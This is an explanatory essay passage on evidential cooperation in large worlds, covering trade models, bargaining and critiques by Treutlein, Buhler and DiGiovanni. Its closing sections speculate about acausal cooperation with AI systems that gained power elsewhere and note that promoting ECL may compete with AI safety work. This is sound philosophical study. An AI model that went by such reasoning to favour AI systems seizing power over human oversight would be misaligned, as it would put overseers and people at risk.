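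EU(t) = u(t → t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′ → t)

where the sum runs over all types, including t itself. The first term is what she produces for herself. When n is large, it is negligible compared with the second, which is what everyone else produces for her.

Now compare a proposed compromise with a world in which every player pursues only her own values. Let G(t′) be the extra utility that each player of type t′ would produce for type t under the compromise, and let L be what each player of type t would stop producing for it. Players of type t gain if

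Σ p(t′ | t) × G(t′) > p(t | t) × L

where the sum now leaves out t itself. For Mira, G is 100 and L is 1, so she gains if she thinks that at least about 1 per cent of the others are art lovers. If she is certain that everyone is of her own type, no trade is possible.

Treutlein argues that p(t′ | t) can also account for doubts about whether the others are similar enough to cooperate. One way is to weight each agent by Mira's C with it. Suppose that 10 per cent of agents share her values and have a C of 0.5 with her, while the other 90 per cent have a C of 0.01. The others then make up only 15 per cent of the weighted total (0.009 out of 0.059), and that is the figure to use in the condition.

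### How quickly the gains shrink

The gains from trade depend on how fast the returns to each goal diminish. Treutlein considers two types of player with equal resources, which each player can divide between the two types' goals. With square-root returns, a quarter of a player's resources produces half the value that all of them would. If each type believes that half the other players are of the other type, both do best by dividing their resources equally between the goals. Without the trade, each goal gets a value of 1 from half the players and nothing from the rest, for an average of 0.5 per player. With it, each goal gets √0.5, or about 0.71, from every player, which is 41 per cent more.

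Now suppose each player believes that only a quarter of the other players are of the opposite type. An equal split would give too much away, so each player devotes only 10 per cent of her resources to the other goal, and the gain is about 5 per cent. The gain is smaller because each type has fewer partners and each partner gives less. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease", a term from Armstrong, and finds that with square-root returns the gains fall roughly with the square of the share of players believed to be of the opposite type.

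With logarithmic returns, the first units of a resource matter even more, and the gains shrink more slowly. The table shows the best symmetrical trade for both cases. In the logarithmic columns, each player has 99 units of resources, and x units produce a value of log(1 + x).

| Share of others believed to be of the other type | Square root: share given | Square root: gain | Logarithm: share given | Logarithm: gain |
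|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% | 24% | 17% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 4% | 1.0% |

Even Mira's knowledge of her own values can put her in a lower row of this table. Suppose she first considered every possible division of agents between the two goals equally likely. Her own case is then one observation, and by the rule Dana used for earlier players, she should expect two thirds of agents to share her goal and one third to have the other. With square-root returns, the gain then drops from 41 to 12 per cent. An updateless Mira would keep her values but still use one half, and so expect the full 41 per cent.

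### Agreeing on terms without talking

The agents also have to settle on the same compromise without discussion. Treutlein shows that they can't get the most out of the trade unless they all maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities. For example, suppose that a unit of resources produces either two units of relief from suffering or one work of art in Mira's world, and either three units of relief or one work of art in the art lover's. Mira counts a work of art as worth 1.5 units of relief, so she produces relief. The art lover counts it as worth 4, so she produces art. If they swapped tasks, the universe would have just as much art and one more unit of relief. They would swap if both counted a work of art as worth 2.5 units of relief.

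Oesterheld had suggested rescaling everyone's utilities to a common standard and adding them up. Treutlein objects that some agents could then end up worse off than if nobody had compromised, for instance if the rescaling gave art so much weight that nobody relieved any suffering. He prefers a bargaining solution, and considers John Nash's the most promising. It selects the outcome with the largest product of everyone's gains, so it would choose gains of 10 and 10 (a product of 100) over gains of 25 and 3 (a product of 75). Agents who can't talk to each other might all settle on this solution because it follows from a few plausible principles.

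This approach has two weaknesses. To calculate gains, the agents must agree on what would happen without a compromise, which isn't obvious when they never bargain. Some subgroup might also do better by making a separate deal. Treutlein proves that at least one compromise is safe from such breakaways if each subgroup expects outsiders to respond in the way that hurts it most while still pursuing their own goals efficiently. If outsiders would instead go back to pursuing their own goals separately, there may be no safe compromise, because a deal between two agents can leave a third worse off than no deal.

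Treutlein also extends Spohn's theorem to this setting, showing that a compromise is a dependency equilibrium if every type does at least as well under it as when all pursue only their own values. As in the donation game, the theorem does not determine what the agents should believe, and in particular how much Mira's choice indicates about agents who want something else.

### Do shared origins bring shared values?

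Oesterheld argues that our decisions are correlated with those of agents whose values differ from ours, at least when the decision is whether to cooperate. The same decision procedure can be used to pursue almost any goals. Mira and the art lover could both work through the same argument for ECL and differ only in the values they plug into it.

This shows that such partners are possible, but the trade depends on how common they are among the agents who decide like Mira. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), Jim Buhler doubts that they are common. He accepts ECL in theory but denies that it should change what anyone does in practice, though he warns that the piece states his views more strongly than he held them.

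His argument starts from the conditions that Dana and Dennis had to meet: compatible decision theories, similar ways of processing evidence, and compatible evidence. He thinks people underestimate how hard the last two are to satisfy. A person told the same fact on two different days may draw different conclusions because of her mood or who told her. If even she is barely correlated with herself, an alien who meets all the conditions would be an extraordinary coincidence.

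Buhler compares this to biology. When two animals look and behave alike, the likeliest explanation is common ancestry. Unrelated species sometimes evolve the same features, but much more rarely. He thinks that agents who decide alike will also mostly do so because they have similar origins, which tend to produce similar values. The remaining few, whose values differ from Mira's, could want almost anything. He thinks that if she tries to guess what they want, she is more likely to waste her resources than to gain from the trade.

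Part of this argument works against its conclusion. If small differences easily break correlations, they also weaken Mira's correlation with agents who share her values, so C_same falls along with C_other. She cares about the ratio of the two, and fragility alone doesn't make that ratio worse. For simplicity, Buhler treats two agents as either correlated or not. If correlation comes in degrees, fragility means only that most values of C are small.

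The biological comparison is also less clear-cut than it seems. Distant agents have no ancestors in common with Mira, so a similar origin can only mean a similar kind of history. In a large enough universe, some agents will have had almost exactly her history until the age of fifteen, when they read a different book and came to care about art. They would reason as she does because of a similar upbringing, but they would not share her values. People on Earth who grew up together often differ in this way. And if a change of mood can alter Mira's conclusions, small events can presumably also alter what she comes to care about.

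Buhler's point about guessing is harder to answer. Mira can't list the goals of agents she knows nothing about, and those agents can't list hers. If everyone aims at the wrong goals half the time, and achieves nothing for their partners when they do, the 100 units become 50 on average, and the trade still looks good. If cooperating had produced only 1.5 units for each unit given up, the same errors would make it a losing trade. So uncertainty about values restricts ECL to cases where the benefit to others is much larger than what the helper gives up, which is a weaker conclusion than Buhler's view that ECL should change nothing.

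### When values influence the choice itself

Buhler later considered his piece superseded by DiGiovanni's, which he thinks makes the same case better. In DiGiovanni's model of decision-making, agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He applies this conclusion to people and early AI systems, and thinks it probably holds for advanced superintelligences too. He says in a note that the piece "basically holds up", though he considers other topics more important.

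One way such a correlation could arise is that agents don't decide by abstract argument alone. Mira's horror of suffering may pull her toward compromise or away from it, and it will pull others who share that horror in the same direction. Suppose each agent follows a shared argument with probability w and otherwise follows the pull of her own values. The argument is equally likely to favor cooperating or defecting, and so is the pull of each set of values. Agents with the same values then have two things in common, while agents with different values have only the argument:

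| How often agents follow the argument (w) | C_same | C_other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.36 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.09 | 6.4 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.01 | 82 |
| 5% | 0.905 | 0.0025 | 362 |

With 100 units at stake for each one she gives up, Mira should cooperate in the first three rows. If she faced Rose's stakes, where giving up a dollar brought the other person three, Mira should cooperate only in the first row. So "much more correlated" could be true and make no difference to what Mira should do, or it could rule out nearly all such trades.

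These figures assume that Mira doesn't know which way her values pull her. If she does, she is like Rose once she knew her temperament: only the shared argument still counts, and C is w/(2 − w) for both groups. Even at a w of 10 per cent, C_same and C_other are both about 0.05, and she should cooperate. (By the reasoning that kept Rose's C at 0.36 after her test, an updateless Mira would still use the figures in the table.)

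A critic of ECL who accepts EDT therefore has to show that values also affect decisions in ways that introspection doesn't reveal. This is plausible, since people who care intensely about suffering may, without noticing, find some arguments more convincing than other people do. But the effect would have to be large, because Mira should defect only if her total influence on those who share her values is more than a hundred times her total influence on the rest. A defender of ECL has to argue the opposite, and it isn't enough to show that any goal can be combined with any decision procedure. Nobody has measured either kind of influence, even among people, and observing how often agents choose alike would not by itself settle what Mira should believe about her own case.

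### Moving the decision to a higher level

One reply to the critics is that Mira's choice is less specific to her than it seems. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that the relevant decision is whether to commit, from now on, to benefiting the combined values of the agents one cooperates with. According to the paper, this commitment is likely to occur naturally to many kinds of agents, all of whom are in a fairly similar position when they consider it. What each agent wants and can do matters only later. In the model above, such a decision would have a high w.

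This would also answer a worry about agents whose options don't match. In the collection's example, a partner can pay one dollar to bring you ten, while you can send the partner any sum. It isn't clear which sum would correspond to the partner's paying. If the partner could also give you a dollar at no cost, the two of you might even disagree about what counts as doing nothing. The collection mentions unpublished work arguing that such mismatches are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant, but it disagrees, mainly out of optimism about the general commitment.

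Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, also looks for a more abstract decision. He suspects that ECL recommends cooperation even between agents in very different situations, and proposes that each try to approximate an ideal procedure that takes into account everyone else who faces this kind of decision. Two agents could then follow the same procedure and do completely different things.

A commenter on the collection calls the assumption about commitment a "huge crux" and isn't convinced by it. Resolving to do something doesn't ensure that one will do it. Suppose Mira makes the commitment today and next year gets the chance to found the society of artists. She then has to decide again, and her new decision is evidence mainly about agents who face that sort of concrete choice. She already knows that she made the commitment, so keeping it gives her no further evidence about who else made one. She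 is in the same position as the player who has lost Omega's coin toss.

She could try to bind herself to her resolution by changing her values, perhaps by spending years among people who care about art. That would be hard to undo if she later found a flaw in the argument. It would also be a much more specific decision than the general commitment, so fewer agents elsewhere would be making the same one. Updateless agents would not have this problem, but for people who follow ordinary EDT, the reply works only if they can bind themselves.

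As a fallback, the collection avoids relying on precise guesses about who the partners are. Even if Mira can cooperate with only a narrow group, its members' values may roughly represent those of a larger group that is easier to study, such as all evolved civilizations and any digital descendants. Buhler doubts this too, because he thinks only a few unusual paths lead to deciding as Mira does, and that beings with different values are unlikely to take those paths equally often. To limit the damage if Buhler is right, the collection recommends acts that many value systems would welcome and that sacrifice little by one's own values.

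### Alien civilizations and AI systems

The guiding principle in Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* is to benefit the values of people whose decisions might correlate with ours. Finnveden has estimated that ECL makes benefiting alien civilizations 1.5 to 10 times as valuable. The evidence that others will reciprocate would then add a reason to help that is half to nine times as strong as the one we already had. If someone cared nothing about aliens' goals to begin with, a multiplier would not give her a reason to help, so we have to calculate the evidential benefit separately for her, as we did for Mira.

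Treutlein suggests that people who campaign for their own moral views may cancel out each other's efforts. If Mira tries to persuade her world to care more about suffering, that is evidence that art lovers elsewhere are trying to persuade theirs to care more about art. Oesterheld therefore favors promoting moral reflection and respect for a variety of values. He also thinks it may be most important to ensure that future superintelligent AI systems reason correctly about decision theory, since they would be much better than we are at working out what distant agents want.

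Such systems might be partners as well as tools. Finnveden asks whether human choices are evidence about the choices of AI systems with different values. An AI system that learned to reason from human writing could approach these problems much as people do but have entirely different goals. It would be an exception to Buhler's rule that similar origins bring similar values, and Mira needs a partner like this, with similar reasoning and different values. For example, people might leave some resources to the goals of AI systems that never gained power, hoping that AI systems that did gain power elsewhere leave something to people. Because both reason in similar ways, the people's choice would be evidence that those AI systems choose likewise.

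However, the two sides may have different information. An AI system that has read a detailed history of what people did with their power has better evidence about them than its own choice could provide. Its C with those people would be close to zero, as Dana's was after she heard the forecast, even if people's choices were still good evidence about the system's. It would then have an evidential reason to help only if it was uncertain about other people in places it had no records of.

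*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* argues that trying to make powerful AI systems practise ECL is already a way of cooperating. If one civilization makes the effort, that is evidence that others do too, and all of them benefit from those that succeed. The effort has to be sincere, because a token effort would be evidence of token efforts elsewhere. The collection concedes that this work could compete with work on making AI systems safe, and Treutlein notes that promoting ECL might worsen other risks from AI.

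One commenter thinks people are unlikely to solve decision theory in time, and suggests making AI systems good at philosophy and leaving it to them. In reply, one of the collection's authors agrees with much of this and admits to being unexcited by existing ideas for promoting ECL. If competent reasoners would all eventually reach the same view of ECL, little depends on what people do about it now. The collection's case for acting early is strongest if they would reach different views, but then Mira also has less reason to think that distant agents will reason their way to her conclusion.
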